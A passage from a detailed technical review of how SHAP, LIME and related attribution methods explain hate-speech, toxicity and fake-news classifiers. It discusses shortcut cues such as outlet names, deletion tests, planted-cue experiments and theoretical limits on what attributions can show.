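Other words are harder to judge. In a third dataset, "Hollywood" and "CBS" were among the best predictors of abuse, because antisemitic posts often claim that Jews control the American media. A detector may need the word "Hollywood" to recognise that claim, but most people who mention Hollywood are talking about films.

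Razo and Kübler (2020), in *Investigating Sampling Bias in Abusive Language Detection*, questioned how much of the difference between datasets comes from the search by drawing random and topic-based samples from the same two large collections. F1 on abusive posts fell from 65.6 with random samples to 52.0 with topic-based samples for Wikipedia comments, and from 33.7 to 28.9 for comments on news sites. The gap between the two collections was larger than either drop, which supports their conclusion that the source of the texts can matter more than the sampling. However, their experiment measures how hard the abuse is to detect, and a topic word can become a cue whether detection is easy or hard.

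### Labels inherited from a publisher

Checking news articles one by one is slow, so dataset creators often rate each outlet and give all its articles the same label. *Interpretable Propaganda Detection in News Articles* (2021) explains that the propaganda classifier Proppy learned from labels of this kind. A detector trained on such labels can do well by recognising the outlet.

In *Explainable Misinformation Detection from Text*, Bašić, Fuckner and Wiggers measured this on NELA-GT-2019, a collection of 1.12 million articles from 260 outlets. They trained a logistic regression and DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, on 10,000 articles. They divided the articles at random in one version of the experiment, and by outlet in the other, so that no outlet appeared in both the training and the test data.

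| Detector | Accuracy, random split | Accuracy, separate outlets |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 83.8% | 74.5% |
| DistilBERT | 91.3% | 75.4% |

DistilBERT lost nearly all its advantage on unfamiliar outlets. Both detectors still did much better than the 50% expected from guessing, so some of what they learned carries over, perhaps because unreliable outlets resemble one another.

The problem is more extreme in ISOT, a popular fake-news dataset whose real articles all come from Reuters. Verma (2026), in *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?*, found the agency's name in 99.2% of the real articles and 0.04% of the fake ones. Removing the name and the many duplicate articles lowered F1 only from 0.994 to 0.981. Verma then deleted the 1,000 words with the largest weights and retrained the classifier, which still reached an F1 of 0.926. The deleted words included "said", "washington" and the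 days of the week, which are typical of news agency reports, and "video", "featured" and "getty", which come from web pages and photo credits. A developer who tried to fix the classifier by removing suspicious words from the top of the ranking would therefore have to remove a very large number of them.

Verma's detectors did barely better than guessing (AUCs between 0.54 and 0.57) on LIAR, a separate set of fact-checked political statements. The difference in length may explain some of this failure, since the LIAR statements average 18 words and the ISOT articles 415. But the result is no evidence that the detectors had learned to recognise falsehood.

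In *Trust Oriented Explainable AI for Fake News Detection*, Siwek, Stankowski and Stodolski (2026) applied SHAP, LIME and a gradient-based method to two neural networks trained on the same dataset. For one network, deleting an average of about five top-ranked words was enough to reverse a prediction. Siwek and colleagues conclude that each method "captures meaningful linguistic signal". The deletions are good evidence that the network used those words, but not of whether the words are signs of falsehood or habits of Reuters' writing. One of the articles they display contains the notice that Reuters has not edited the statements in it.

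Agency vocabulary also appears in *Explaining News Bias Detection* (2025), where "said" and "tuesday" were among the words with the largest SHAP values in texts that a detector had wrongly classified as biased. Both words pushed the prediction towards "not biased". In *Exposing propaganda* (2024), the number of punctuation marks had the most influence on a propaganda classifier, and regular articles contained more of them. This difference could reflect how propagandists write or how particular newsrooms edit.

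Testing on separate outlets is only informative if the detector works. In *Reliable News or Propagandist News?* (2026), a text-only propaganda detector had an F1 of 88.5 and an accuracy of 79.45% on a random split, but an F1 of 0 and an accuracy of 20.54% on separate outlets. A classifier would get almost exactly these figures by labelling every article as propaganda on the random split and none on the separate outlets. The detector may therefore never have learned to recognise outlets, and the drop in F1 may not show a failure to generalise.

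### Why the outlet names vanished from a SHAP ranking

Bašić and colleagues used their logistic regression to check SHAP because the model's weights are visible. Of the 50 features with the largest weights, only 18 were also among the 50 with the largest mean absolute SHAP values. "Tass", the Russian news agency, ranked third by weight but 30th by SHAP. "Ap", "natural news", "breitbart" and "cnn" were in the top 50 by weight but not by SHAP. The SHAP list contained many words like "in", "at" and "the", although "the" ranked 6,557th by weight.

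They conclude that SHAP might not be suitable for text. A more likely cause of the ranking is that SHAP values are averaged over all articles, which favours common words. In a linear classifier, a word's SHAP value is its weight times the difference between its TF-IDF value in the article and its average TF-IDF value. Suppose "tass" has a weight of 8 and appears in 1% of articles, with a TF-IDF value of 0.1 in each. Its mean absolute SHAP value is 0.016. If "the" has a weight of 0.5 but its TF-IDF value typically differs from its average by 0.05, it scores 0.025 and ranks higher. Averaged only over the articles that contain it, "tass" would score 0.79.

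The same formula also explains why one word was the top contributor to "reliable" in some articles and to "unreliable" in others, which Bašić and colleagues consider impossible for a linear model. A word's SHAP value changes sign when the word is rarer in an article than on average. The explanations may therefore have been accurate, but anyone who saw only the ranking would have missed that the detector relied on outlet names.

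It is also risky to infer from a lack of topic words in a ranking that a system does not rely on topic, because those words could be influential where they occur and still be too rare to make the list. *SiBot* makes this inference about a system that identifies which language model wrote a text. The system's SHAP ranking starts with general words such as "things", "people" and "important", which the paper takes as direct evidence that the system relies on style and not on topic.

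### Words from the time of collection

People who abuse politicians online tend to target those in the news. *Listening to Affected Communities to Define Extreme Speech* (2022) averaged LIME weights for a detector of extreme speech in four countries. The German top ten included "Merkel", "Merkels" and the word for "government", along with words for Jews and Muslims. The Kenyan list included "ruto", after the politician William Ruto, and the names of two ethnic groups. Angela Merkel left office in December 2021, so a detector that depends on "Merkel" may be less useful against abuse of later chancellors and may flag ordinary discussion of her time in office.

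Political terms can also mislead a toxicity detector. *Beyond Accuracy* used SHAP to trace false alarms to single words, and some of those words were political terms. The detector, a RoBERTa model trained on 20,000 news comments from the Civil Comments dataset, classified 94% of 4,000 test comments correctly, compared with 92% for labeling every comment harmless. The detector made 118 false alarms and missed 120 of the 316 toxic comments.

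One of the false alarms is a comment that sarcastically accuses Hillary Clinton of looking down on "us poor, deplorable masses". "Deplorable" is normally an insult, but after Clinton used it to describe Donald Trump's supporters in 2016, some of them proudly applied it to themselves. Without this context, a detector could easily mistake the commenter's self-description for an attack. The comment is also hostile to Clinton, so some readers might disagree with the harmless label. The study discusses selected examples and does not count how many of the 118 false alarms follow this pattern.

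Classifiers can also treat words as signs that a post is harmless. According to LIME in *AI Enabled User-Specific Cyberbullying Severity Detection with Explainability* (2025), "live" and "nowplaying" pushed a post towards "not bullying", and the study treats them as positive words. "Nowplaying" is a hashtag for sharing music. It probably reflects the kind of post more than how the poster treats other people, and a bully could add it to an insult.

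### Text written by a language model

Some developers now have a language model write the training texts. In *Ben-Misandry*, Nipu, Mitra and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4.1 write 5,000 Bengali comments for detectors of hatred of men. They defined five kinds of hostility and a harmless control class, and prompted the model for each. Their best detector correctly classified 96.6% of 500 held-out comments.

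One of the classes covers claims of female supremacy and attempts to derail discussions of men's issues. Its most distinctive word is "kastodi", meaning custody, with a log-odds score of 10.63. The score compares the word's frequency in this class with its frequency in the other five, and a value this high means the word is almost absent from the others. "Kastodi" also had the largest SHAP value in a comment from the class, and LIME gave the same top words as SHAP.

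Nipu and colleagues warn against treating this agreement as confirmation. GPT-4.1 may use a narrower range of phrases for each class than real people do. If it mentions custody whenever someone asks it for derailing comments, the word counts will reflect that pattern and the detector will learn it. SHAP and LIME can then both describe the detector correctly, and all three methods will agree even if the pattern doesn't appear in real comments.

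Four reviewers read 500 of the comments and confirmed most of the labels. This suggests that the comments fit their classes, but it doesn't show that real comments resemble them. Nipu and colleagues point out that harmless discussions of men's issues also mention custody, so a detector that relies on that word could flag a parent asking about family law.

### When more names count as success

In *Hate Speech Detection in Limited Data Contexts using Synthetic Data Generation*, Khullar, Nkemelu and colleagues (2023) see names that influence a detector's predictions as a good sign. They wanted to train detectors for Hindi and Vietnamese, for which they had few labelled examples, so they made synthetic hate speech from hateful English posts. They masked the people and groups under attack, translated the rest by machine and filled the gaps with local targets from a table that native speakers had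 compiled. For comparison, they also translated the posts without changing the targets.

They then averaged each word's SHAP values over the test posts and calculated how much of the top 20 words' contribution came from entities, meaning the names of people, groups and countries.

| | Plain translation | Local targets inserted |
|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 31% | 38% |
| Vietnamese | 13% | 59% |

Khullar and colleagues call the Vietnamese result even more promising than the Hindi one. Their reasoning is partly sensible, because hate speech needs a target and a detector trained on American targets will not have learned the local ones. But they added synthetic posts only to the hateful class, so every name they inserted came with a hateful label. One example replaces the original target of an insult with Bhagat Singh, a hero of India's independence movement. A detector could learn from such posts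 that the name is a sign of hate, and this would also raise the entities' share.

The detectors' scores barely support the favourable reading. In Vietnamese, where the share rose most, inserting local targets gave a lower F1 than plain translation at six of the seven amounts of synthetic data, and both methods always scored below the 64.3 of a detector trained without synthetic posts. In Hindi, local targets did better than plain translation at six of the seven amounts. But on Hindi posts from a different source, F1 fell from 50.8 without synthetic posts to between 41.7 and 46.2 with local targets. Plain translation did about as badly there, so the inserted names can't be the only cause of the drop.

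### Evidence that can decide between the readings

The most direct evidence would be the detector's false positive rate on real, harmless posts that mention the inserted names. Wiegand and colleagues' test with football tweets is a model, and it can be done without explanation software once someone has a word to check. The same approach would work for Bengali comments about custody. A low false positive rate would support Khullar and colleagues' view that the detector uses names correctly, provided the detector also catches hateful posts about the same targets.

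Removing the words and retraining the detector gives another kind of evidence, but the score on the original dataset is not enough, because it can fall whether the detector has lost a useful word or a shortcut. Testing on a second, independently collected dataset helps to distinguish the two. The words were probably a shortcut if the score falls on the first dataset and rises on the second, and probably useful if it falls on both.

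In *Enhancing Disinformation Detection with Explainable AI and Named Entity Replacement*, González Silot, Martínez Cámara and colleagues (2025) worked with three sets of tweets about COVID-19. SHAP had shown that their detector relied on the placeholder for web links and, after they removed it, on names such as "Rwanda" and "Netflix". They deleted links, hashtags, emoticons and usernames, replaced each name with its category, such as "location", and retrained the detector. The table gives F1 before and after these changes, with tests on the dataset the detector was trained on in bold.

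| Trained on | Tested on Constraint | Tested on CTF | Tested on COVID-19 Fake News |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constraint | **98.5 → 97.0** | 31.5 → 54.0 | 55.0 → 59.0 |
| CTF | 26.1 → 66.3 | **96.5 → 96.5** | 31.0 → 41.9 |
| COVID-19 Fake News | 25.4 → 66.7 | 54.2 → 52.9 | **99.1 → 90.3** |

Five of the six scores on other datasets rose, which is good evidence that the removed material included shortcuts. The gains are less impressive than they look, because four of the six original scores were below what a classifier would get by always giving the same answer (an F1 of about 33 by this measure on balanced data). González Silot and colleagues evaluated the cleaning and the name replacement together on the other datasets, so the gains don't show how much of the problem came from names.

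Names are not always shortcuts. In *Cross-Domain Learning for Classifying Propaganda in Online Contents* (2020), leaving out proper nouns clearly lowered performance when propaganda detectors were trained on one kind of source, such as news, and tested on another, such as speeches. Some names evidently remained informative in the new setting, and a rule that deletes every name would remove these along with the names of news agencies.

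If no second dataset is available, the developer can split the first one differently, but the suspected cue has to differ between the training and test sets. Verma's classifier did almost as well on later articles as on a random sample, because Reuters kept its style from one year to the next. It did worse when the training and test articles covered different topics, but all the real articles still came from Reuters, so that test probably understates the problem.

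SHAP can help compare datasets. *Bias and comparison framework for abusive language datasets* trains one detector on each dataset and explains their predictions for the same text. If only one detector treats "football" as a sign of abuse, the likely source is its training data. If they all do, the datasets may share the same bias, since their creators may have searched for similar words.

The hardest case is a cue that also defines the label. *Fake News Theories* (2026) reports that SHAP ranked source credibility as the most important feature of a fake-news detector, and presents this as a success because people also judge news by its source. Credibility is reasonable to consider, but if a dataset's labels come from ratings of publishers, it will rank first whether or not it helps to identify false articles. Testing whether it helps would require checking articles individually, including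 false ones from reputable outlets and accurate ones from unreliable outlets.

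## Whether attributions report what the model uses

Because their classifier was linear, Bašić and colleagues could compare SHAP's ranking with the classifier's weights and see that the ranking had left out the names of news outlets. Researchers can't check explanations of scores from BERT or the commercial services this way, and a wrong explanation can look as convincing as a correct one.

An explanation is faithful if it matches what the model used. It is plausible if people agree with it, for instance because it highlights the words they would have picked. Carvalho, Gonçalo Oliveira and Silva (2026), in *Unsupervised Evaluation of Explanations for Hate Speech Classification in Portuguese*, measured something close to both. They used 7,000 Instagram comments, half of them offensive, in which two annotators had marked the words that made a comment offensive. They trained an XGBoost classifier,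 deleted the words that each explanation method had picked out, and classified the comments again. F1 was 0.79 before any deletion.

| Words deleted | F1 afterwards | Overlap with the annotators' words |
|---|---|---|
| Picked by SHAP | 0.42 | 0.12 |
| Picked by LIME | 0.51 | 0.40 |
| Marked by the annotators | 0.52 | – |
| Random | 0.61 | 0.21 |
| Random, but not marked by the annotators | 0.64 | 0.09 |

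The overlap is the number of words on both lists divided by the number on either. SHAP's words matched the annotators' choices less well than random words did, yet deleting SHAP's words hurt the classifier's predictions the most. A moderator who saw explanations from both SHAP and LIME would probably trust LIME's more.

SHAP's lead over LIME is less certain than it looks in the table. Carvalho and colleagues tried several rules for choosing how many words to delete and reported the lowest F1 for each method, so the methods may have deleted different numbers of words. With a second classifier, a random forest, SHAP picked an average of almost 12 words per comment, and the comments average only 12 to 15 words. Deleting the picked words lowered F1 to 0.40, but almost any method would do that by deleting most of the text.

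### Deletion tests

Carvalho and colleagues' experiment is a deletion test. The idea is that if the model relied on certain words, its output should change when they are gone. Researchers usually run the test in both directions. If *f* is the probability of the predicted label, *x* is the text and *S* is the set of top-ranked words, then

comprehensiveness = *f*(*x*) − *f*(*x* without *S*)

sufficiency = *f*(*x*) − *f*(only *S*)

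A good explanation should have high comprehensiveness and a sufficiency near zero, since the top words alone should nearly reproduce the prediction. Sufficiency here is the probability lost when only the top words are kept, so low values are good, unlike in the scores of Balkır and colleagues. The invented linear detector gave "My Muslim neighbours are kind" a 0.60 probability of being hateful, which fell to 0.15 without "Muslim", so the comprehensiveness of that word is about 0.45. "Muslim" on its own gets 0.75, which is higher than the full sentence gets, so its sufficiency is −0.15.

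Siwek and colleagues ran both tests on their two fake-news classifiers, a convolutional network and an LSTM (long short-term memory network). The LSTM reads the article in order and keeps a memory of what it has read. Besides SHAP and LIME, they tested integrated gradients, which moves step by step from an empty text to the real one and averages how strongly the output responds to each word along the way.

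| | LSTM: comprehensiveness | LSTM: sufficiency | Convolutional: comprehensiveness | Convolutional: sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | **0.086** | **0.491** | 0.127 | 0.399 |
| LIME | 0.007 | 0.508 | 0.173 | 0.226 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.014 | 0.503 | **0.287** | **0.201** |

SHAP came first on one network and last on the other. This may partly reflect computing time, because SHAP used only 100 masked versions of each article, which could be up to 750 tokens long, while LIME used about 1,000. The LSTM's comprehensiveness figures are also suspiciously small. In the published formula, *f* is the probability that an article is real, even when the network calls it fake, so deleting good evidence that an article is fake would raise *f* and count against the explanation.

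A bigger problem is that deletion tests can be circular. The simplest attribution method, leave-one-out, scores a word by the fall in output when that word is removed:

φ(*w*) = *f*(*x*) − *f*(*x* without *w*)

Leave-one-out scores a word by how much the model's output drops when that word is deleted, which is the comprehensiveness of a single word. No other method can therefore beat it when the test deletes one word, whether or not deletion is a good way to find out what the model uses. SHAP and LIME also build their scores from deletions, so they share some of this advantage. In Siwek and colleagues' experiment, integrated gradients had the advantage instead. The test replaced deleted words with padding, the filler that brings short articles up to the standard length, and integrated gradients starts from an empty text made entirely of padding.

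Adding words back in ranked order, starting from an empty text, has the opposite weakness. According to *Nonlinear Axiomatic Attribution for Cooperative Games* (2026), two models can have identical Shapley values for a text of three or more words and still differ in which order of adding the words raises the score fastest. A poor result on such a test therefore doesn't mean the software miscalculated the SHAP values.

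Carvalho and colleagues compared a method with random deletion, which at least shows that the chosen words matter more than others. But if a model reacts to damaged text regardless of which words are missing, that reaction affects both the explanation and the test.

### Planting a cue and looking for it

The circularity disappears if the researcher already knows the right answer. In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) made sure they did by planting cues in collections of short film-review sentences, full film reviews and Wikipedia comments labelled for toxicity.

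1. They made up new tokens that occurred nowhere in the data.
2. They copied some of the texts, inserted the tokens at random places and set the label by a rule. In the simplest rule, one token meant "toxic" and another "not toxic". In the second, such a token counted only if a further token was also present. In the third, the order of two tokens decided the label.
3. They trained a model on the original texts plus these copies, which made the dataset 20% larger.
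4. They checked that the model had learned the rule. Models trained this way got at least 99.7% of new planted texts right, and models trained only on the original data got 50%.
5. They ran each attribution method and counted how many of the planted tokens came out on top.

The table shows the results for the toxicity data. When a rule involves two tokens, a score of 0.50 means the method typically found one of them.

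| Method | BERT: one token | BERT: token in context | BERT: ordered pair | LSTM: one token | LSTM: token in context | LSTM: ordered pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient size | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.37 | 0.54 | 0.56 |
| Gradient × input | 0.41 | 0.43 | 0.47 | 1.00 | 0.68 | 0.88 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| LIME, 3,000 copies | 1.00 | 0.59 | 0.78 | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0.66 |

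"Gradient size" is how strongly the output responds to tiny changes in the numbers that represent a word, regardless of direction. It was nearly perfect for BERT and poor for the LSTM, while multiplying the gradient by the input showed the reverse pattern. Small choices in how a method was applied mattered as much as the method itself. When Bastings and colleagues averaged the gradient's numbers instead of taking their overall size, the score for a single token in BERT fell from 0.99 to 0.41.

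LIME always found a single planted token, but in BERT it often missed one of the two tokens when the cue depended on context, as a group's name does in hate speech. Gradient size identifies both tokens but has no sign, so it can show that a detector responds to "Muslim" but not whether the word makes a post look more or less hateful.

Bastings and colleagues did not test SHAP. The most similar method they tested was LIME, but SHAP weights the masked texts differently, so LIME's scores are only a rough guide to how SHAP would perform. They are more relevant to ELI5's TextExplainer. LIME did worse on average when it erased tokens, as TextExplainer does, than when it replaced them with a placeholder.

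The planted tokens were also easy to detect, because each rule held without exception and the tokens had no other meaning. A method that misses a perfect cue is unlikely to do better with a word like "gay" in Dixon and colleagues' training data, but a method that finds the perfect cue may still miss such a word. Bastings and colleagues also trained each model only once.

### Where the errors come from

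Masking creates texts unlike those the model was trained on. If an explainer removes "No" and "deserves" from "No Muslim deserves to die", the detector has to score "Muslim to die", and nothing in its training ensures that the score will be sensible. In *Explaining text classifiers through progressive neighborhood approximation with realistic samples*, Cai, Ntoutsi and colleagues (2023) add that a very short text has too few masked versions to train a surrogate model on. They use a second neural network to generate realistic neighbouring texts, but the explanation then depends on another opaque model, so they also offer a version that edits texts by simpler rules.

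In the planted-cue experiment, LIME's score depended heavily on the placeholder. On the film-review sentences, when the cue depended on context, LIME scored 0.62 with BERT's mask token and 0.88 with the token that stands for unknown words. Bastings and colleagues suggest that the mask token did worse because it never appeared during fine-tuning. SHAP uses the mask token by default for models like BERT, so the same problem could well affect it.

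Correlated words cause a different problem. Suppose "Muslim" and "mosque" nearly always occur together in the training posts. A developer who trains the detector twice may get two equally accurate models, one relying on "Muslim" and the other on "mosque". *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no ranking can then be faithful, stable and complete at once. A complete and stable ranking must put one of the two words above the other and keep that order for both models, so it is unfaithful to one of them.

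The proof is four lines long, and a computer has checked it. The result is a serious obstacle to saying which word matters for detecting hate in general, but an auditor of one detector loses little by giving up stability across retraining. Another option is to stop ranking words against each other. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that single-feature attributions fail even for very simple functions when one group of features is correlated, and that attributions to whole groups can succeed.

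Random sampling adds noise to attributions. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) traces this noise to the choice of word subsets, the choice of background texts and the training of the model. For example, a word's SHAP value depends on how common the word is in the background texts, so each random draw of these texts gives a slightly different value. LIME's noise shrinks with more copies of the text. On the LSTM's toxicity comments, LIME's score for a cue in context rose from 0.58 with 100 copies to 0.84 with 1,000, but only to 0.85 with 3,000.

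The choice between probability and log-odds also matters, because probabilities flatten near 1. If an empty text scores −2 in log-odds and a post contains two insults worth +4 each, the post's probability is 0.998. Deleting one insult lowers it only to 0.88, so each insult looks unimportant as long as the other is there.

Choosing between log-odds and probabilities doesn't affect the word ranking in every method. With gradient size, switching scales multiplies every word's score by the same number, so the ranking stays the same. Integrated gradients averages over many points where that number differs, so switching can change the ranking. On BERT, integrated gradients scored 0.69 with log-odds and about 0.27 with probabilities for a single planted token in the toxicity data.

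### When methods disagree

Two attribution methods can give different values without either being wrong. In the post with two insults, leave-one-out gives each insult 0.12 on the probability scale. Adding the first insult raises the score by 0.76 and adding the second raises it by another 0.12, so SHAP gives each insult the average, 0.44. Leave-one-out measures how the score changes when one word is removed, while SHAP divides the whole score among the words. The leave-one-out value would mislead someone who wants to know whether the detector reacts to insults at all.

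The source of the differences is harder to identify in real models. Bastings and colleagues show a film-review sentence in which "eastwood" scored highest by gradient size, lowest by LIME and in between by integrated gradients. A developer checking whether the classifier reacted to actors' names could have found support for either answer.

Kaeberlein and Alikhani ran leave-one-out, SHAP and LIME on their classifier of football fans' comments. Among words that occurred at least 100 times, all three methods associated hostile ones such as "terrible" and "worst" with losing. The results differed for rarer words. LIME strongly associated "announcers" and "commentators" with winning, but the commentators appeared in SHAP's results only after the researchers grouped words into phrases. Agreement between several methods makes an accident of sampling less likely, but it doesn't confirm a word's importance.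 All three methods remove words, so they can share the errors that come from running the classifier on text with words missing.

### Cues that nobody suspects

The researchers in the planted-cue experiment knew which tokens to look for, but an auditor often doesn't. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) studied this situation in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, using X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs. They trained defective models that relied on a planted signal, such as a hospital's tag in the corner of an X-ray, and sound models that did not. Adding the signal led a defective model to the wrong label more than 85% of the time, and a sound model less than 10%.

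They then compared heat maps from four gradient-based methods with an ideal map that highlights only the tag, on a similarity scale where 1 means identical. When the tag was in a hand X-ray, the defective model's maps scored 0.65 to 0.81. The sound model's maps scored 0.46 to 0.61, although that model did not use the tag. The methods could therefore confirm a suspected reliance on the tag, but they also falsely indicated reliance in a model that ignored it.

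On X-rays without the tag, the maps gave no usable warning. For three of the four methods, the defective model's maps were not very similar to the sound model's (0.35 to 0.39). But a practitioner normally has only one model and no sound model to compare it with, and a map can't highlight a tag that isn't in the picture. Adebayo and colleagues also tested TCAV, the concept method that Nejadgholi and colleagues adapted for text, and a method that looks for influential training examples. Neither exposed a signal that the user had not already thought of. In a study with 200 participants, no type of explanation reliably led people to reject the defective models unless they had been told what to look for.

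*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes how general this is. It measures how well explanations distinguish defective models from sound ones, and argues that some methods may be effective even when the signal is unknown. Practitioners would still need a sound model for comparison.

Adebayo and colleagues did not test SHAP, LIME or any text, and two differences should make text easier to audit. Deletion methods are partly protected from the false alarms, because removing a word that the model ignores changes nothing, apart from any effect of the gap itself. An auditor can also explain thousands of posts and rank the words, or read the weights if the model is linear, which is how "mathew" was found. But with text too, an explanation of a post can't reveal how a transformer reacts to a word that the post doesn't contain, so an auditor who explains only posts about football won't find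 out how the detector treats "Muslim".

### What the impossibility theorem rules out

The most general attack on SHAP is mathematical. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, ask what a user can infer from an attribution about how the model would respond to a change in the input. Their theorem makes these assumptions:

- **Completeness.** The attributions add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output on the background data.
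- **Linearity.** If the model just adds up separate functions of each feature, a feature's attribution depends only on its own function.
- **A flexible model.** The model could behave in any way near the example, and could take simple bent-line shapes elsewhere. Most neural networks are flexible enough.
- **A feature with many values.** The user asks about a limited range of them, and some of the background data lie outside that range.

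SHAP and integrated gradients satisfy the first two. Now suppose the user has a rule for turning an attribution into a yes-or-no answer, such as "the output depends on this feature if its SHAP value is above 0.1". Sensitivity is the chance of a correct "yes" and specificity the chance of a correct "no", each taken for the model on which the rule does worst. The theorem states that for every such rule

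sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1

Tossing a coin achieves exactly 1.

When a model has only one feature, a SHAP value is the difference between the model's score for a post and its average score, so it doesn't show how a small change in that feature would affect the score. Suppose a detector looks only at a post's length, giving 0.6 to posts of 20 to 40 words and 0.2 to all others. If half the background posts fall in that range, the average is 0.4, and a 30-word post gets a SHAP value of 0.6 − 0.4 = +0.2, although adding or removing a few words wouldn't change its score. The SHAP value would also be +0.2 for a second detector that gives the post 0.6 and averages 0.4, but whose score rises steeply with each extra word.

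The theorem does not apply directly to a feature with only two values, such as a word that is either present or masked. But something very similar happens with words. Two of the invented detectors have identical SHAP values for "hate women", although deleting "women" lowers the score of only one.

It is also a worst-case result, and a trained model may behave much better than the one for which the rule fails. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained neural networks on five tabular and three image datasets, and checked whether attributions could predict the effect of small changes. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to guessing in almost every case. LIME and plain gradients did clearly better on some of the tabular datasets, but no method did well on the images.

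These experiments did not use text, and the results on text are less discouraging. In Balkır and colleagues' BERT detectors, SHAP values for group names were associated with false positives. Because of the theorem, nobody can rely on such an association without knowing more about the model.

Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) reach a similar conclusion with a different argument in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*. They call an explanation informative if it narrows down which functions the model could be computing, and they prove that SHAP is not informative for decision trees in general. Better estimation would not solve this problem, since software can already compute SHAP values for trees very precisely. Explanations can become informative if the user already knows that the model is simple enough.

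Bilodeau and colleagues' results leave some ways to learn how a model's output responds to changes in its input. Attributions show this for a linear model, and the gradient shows it for a tiny enough change. In other cases, the user can change the input many times and look at the output. In their example, it takes roughly 20,000 queries to detect with over 90% reliability whether a model is sensitive to any of ten features, provided that its output can't jump too abruptly. Whether one detector scores one post differently without the word "Muslim" is a much narrower question, and answering it takes two queries.

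### Defences of SHAP for narrower uses

Researchers who defend SHAP mostly accept these results but disagree about what follows from them. *Towards trustable SHAP scores* (2024) concedes that SHAP can rank a feature with no influence on a prediction above the most influential one. It attributes this to how SHAP defines the game, not to Shapley's rule for sharing the winnings, and looks for a better definition. A better definition would help with irrelevant features that get credit, but using a single number for a word's effect in every context would still lose information.

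Bhattacharjee and colleagues defend one use of SHAP values, discarding features. Their guarantee requires shuffling each column of the data first, but it holds for Kernel SHAP even if its estimates of the true Shapley values are poor. Two of the three also worked on the negative result for decision trees. The findings are compatible because a value near zero across all the shuffled data is much stronger evidence that a feature can be discarded than a single value for a single text, which rules out very little.

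Sarpong and Commey defend the interventional version of SHAP for debugging. They also report an objection from risk management, where Aas, Jullum and Løland argue that the unrealistic inputs it creates can give correlated features implausibly large values. Sarpong and Commey recommend that every paper name the version it used, but few of the studies of harmful-content detectors do.

Sullivan (2024) offers a philosophical defence of black-box explanations against the criticism that they must be wrong, since a simplified account that matched the model perfectly would be the model. Sullivan replies that science is full of deliberate distortions, known as idealisations, and that falsehood alone is no objection to them. A physicist who ignores friction can get useful answers about a pendulum, but also knows roughly when friction is too large to ignore. The planted-cue experiments are a first step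 toward learning when SHAP's distortions on text are too large to ignore, but they have not yet tested SHAP itself.

### Detectors built on prompted language models

Many detectors are now general-purpose language models prompted to classify posts, and they can also be prompted to explain their classifications. Carvalho and colleagues had Llama 3 (8 billion parameters) and Gemma 3 (12 billion) classify the Instagram comments. A second prompt gave each model its own classification and asked for the words that justified it. Deleting those words lowered F1 from 0.82 to 0.61 for Llama and from 0.87 to 0.65 for Gemma.

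Carvalho and colleagues conclude that SHAP and LIME are more faithful than the lists of words that language models give to explain their own classifications. But they used SHAP and LIME only on tree-based classifiers, and the lists only for language models. They also didn't test the language models with random words deleted. Llama named only about 2.5 words per comment, and deleting them lowered its score by 21 points. Deleting up to seven random words lowered the tree-based classifiers' scores by 18 or 19 points. The lists may therefore be more faithful than the paper suggests. Even so, a model that writes such a list is answering a new question, and it could name the words that people find offensive without having relied on them to classify the comment.

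The choice of model matters for the other methods too. Carvalho and colleagues report that the creators of the same dataset found in 2025 that their best transformer classifiers did not provide faithful explanations. The good results for SHAP came from classifiers that count words, where deleting a word is much more natural.

SHAP and LIME can still explain a prompted model, since they need only inputs and outputs. The auditor has to mask words in the post and leave the instruction intact. The model also has to return a probability for its answer. If it returns only "yes" or "no" and flags a post no matter which words are masked, every word in that post will have an attribution of zero. An auditor can ask the same question many times and use the share of "yes" answers, but that multiplies the number of queries, which is already in the hundreds or thousands per post.

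The placeholder used for a removed word can also distort the attribution. BERT's original training used a mask token throughout, but a generative language model may process "..." as part of the user's post, or a gap as a censored swear word. If the model writes out its reasoning before it answers, it will also generate new reasoning for every masked version of the post. The attribution then mixes the effect of the missing word with the effect of differences in the reasoning.

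## Testing a suspicious word by changing the text

If "Muslim" ranks high for a detector, a developer can change the word in a set of posts and see how the scores change. The ranking helps the developer choose which of several thousand words to test, but it is weak evidence that any one of them matters, because related words share credit and masking produces text that nobody would write.

*LLM Explainability with Counterfactual Chains and Causal Graphs* (2026) calls attribution methods "primarily correlational" and argues that faithful explanations need causal evidence. That description doesn't quite fit SHAP, which does change the text when it masks words. But a moderator can't tell from a SHAP value whether a particular post would have passed if it had been about Christians.

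Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026), in *LIBERTy*, define the effect of a change on one text as

effect = *f*(edited text) − *f*(original text)

where *f* is the classifier's score. The average over many texts is the global effect. They also use these effects to check explanations, which should rank one concept above another only if changing it has the larger effect. The explanation methods they tested left a lot of room for improvement.

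An effect defined this way depends on the specific change made to the text. Deleting "Muslim", replacing it with "Christian" and rewriting the sentence can give three different numbers for the same post.

### Deleting, swapping and rewriting

*Flexible text generation for counterfactual fairness probing* (Fryer, Axelrod and colleagues, 2022) compared these edits on 200 harmless Civil Comments that refer to Islam. The researchers deleted words on a keyword list, swapped the same words for Christian counterparts, or told a language model to "make this not about Muslims". Three of them then rated the results without knowing which method had produced each one.

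| Edit | Fluent | Reference to Islam gone | Same label | Usable overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | 47% | 88% | 99.5% | 33% |
| Swap | 97% | 89% | 100% | 85% |
| Rewrite | 96% | 71% | 96% | 62% |

A usable edit had to pass the first three checks and stay reasonably close to the original meaning.

Deleting a group's name works when the name is an adjective, as in "the Muslim woman". It fails on a comment complaining that an article never mentioned "islam", "islamic" or "Muslim", because deletion leaves three empty pairs of quotation marks. If the score changes, the developer can't tell whether the missing words or the broken sentence caused the change.

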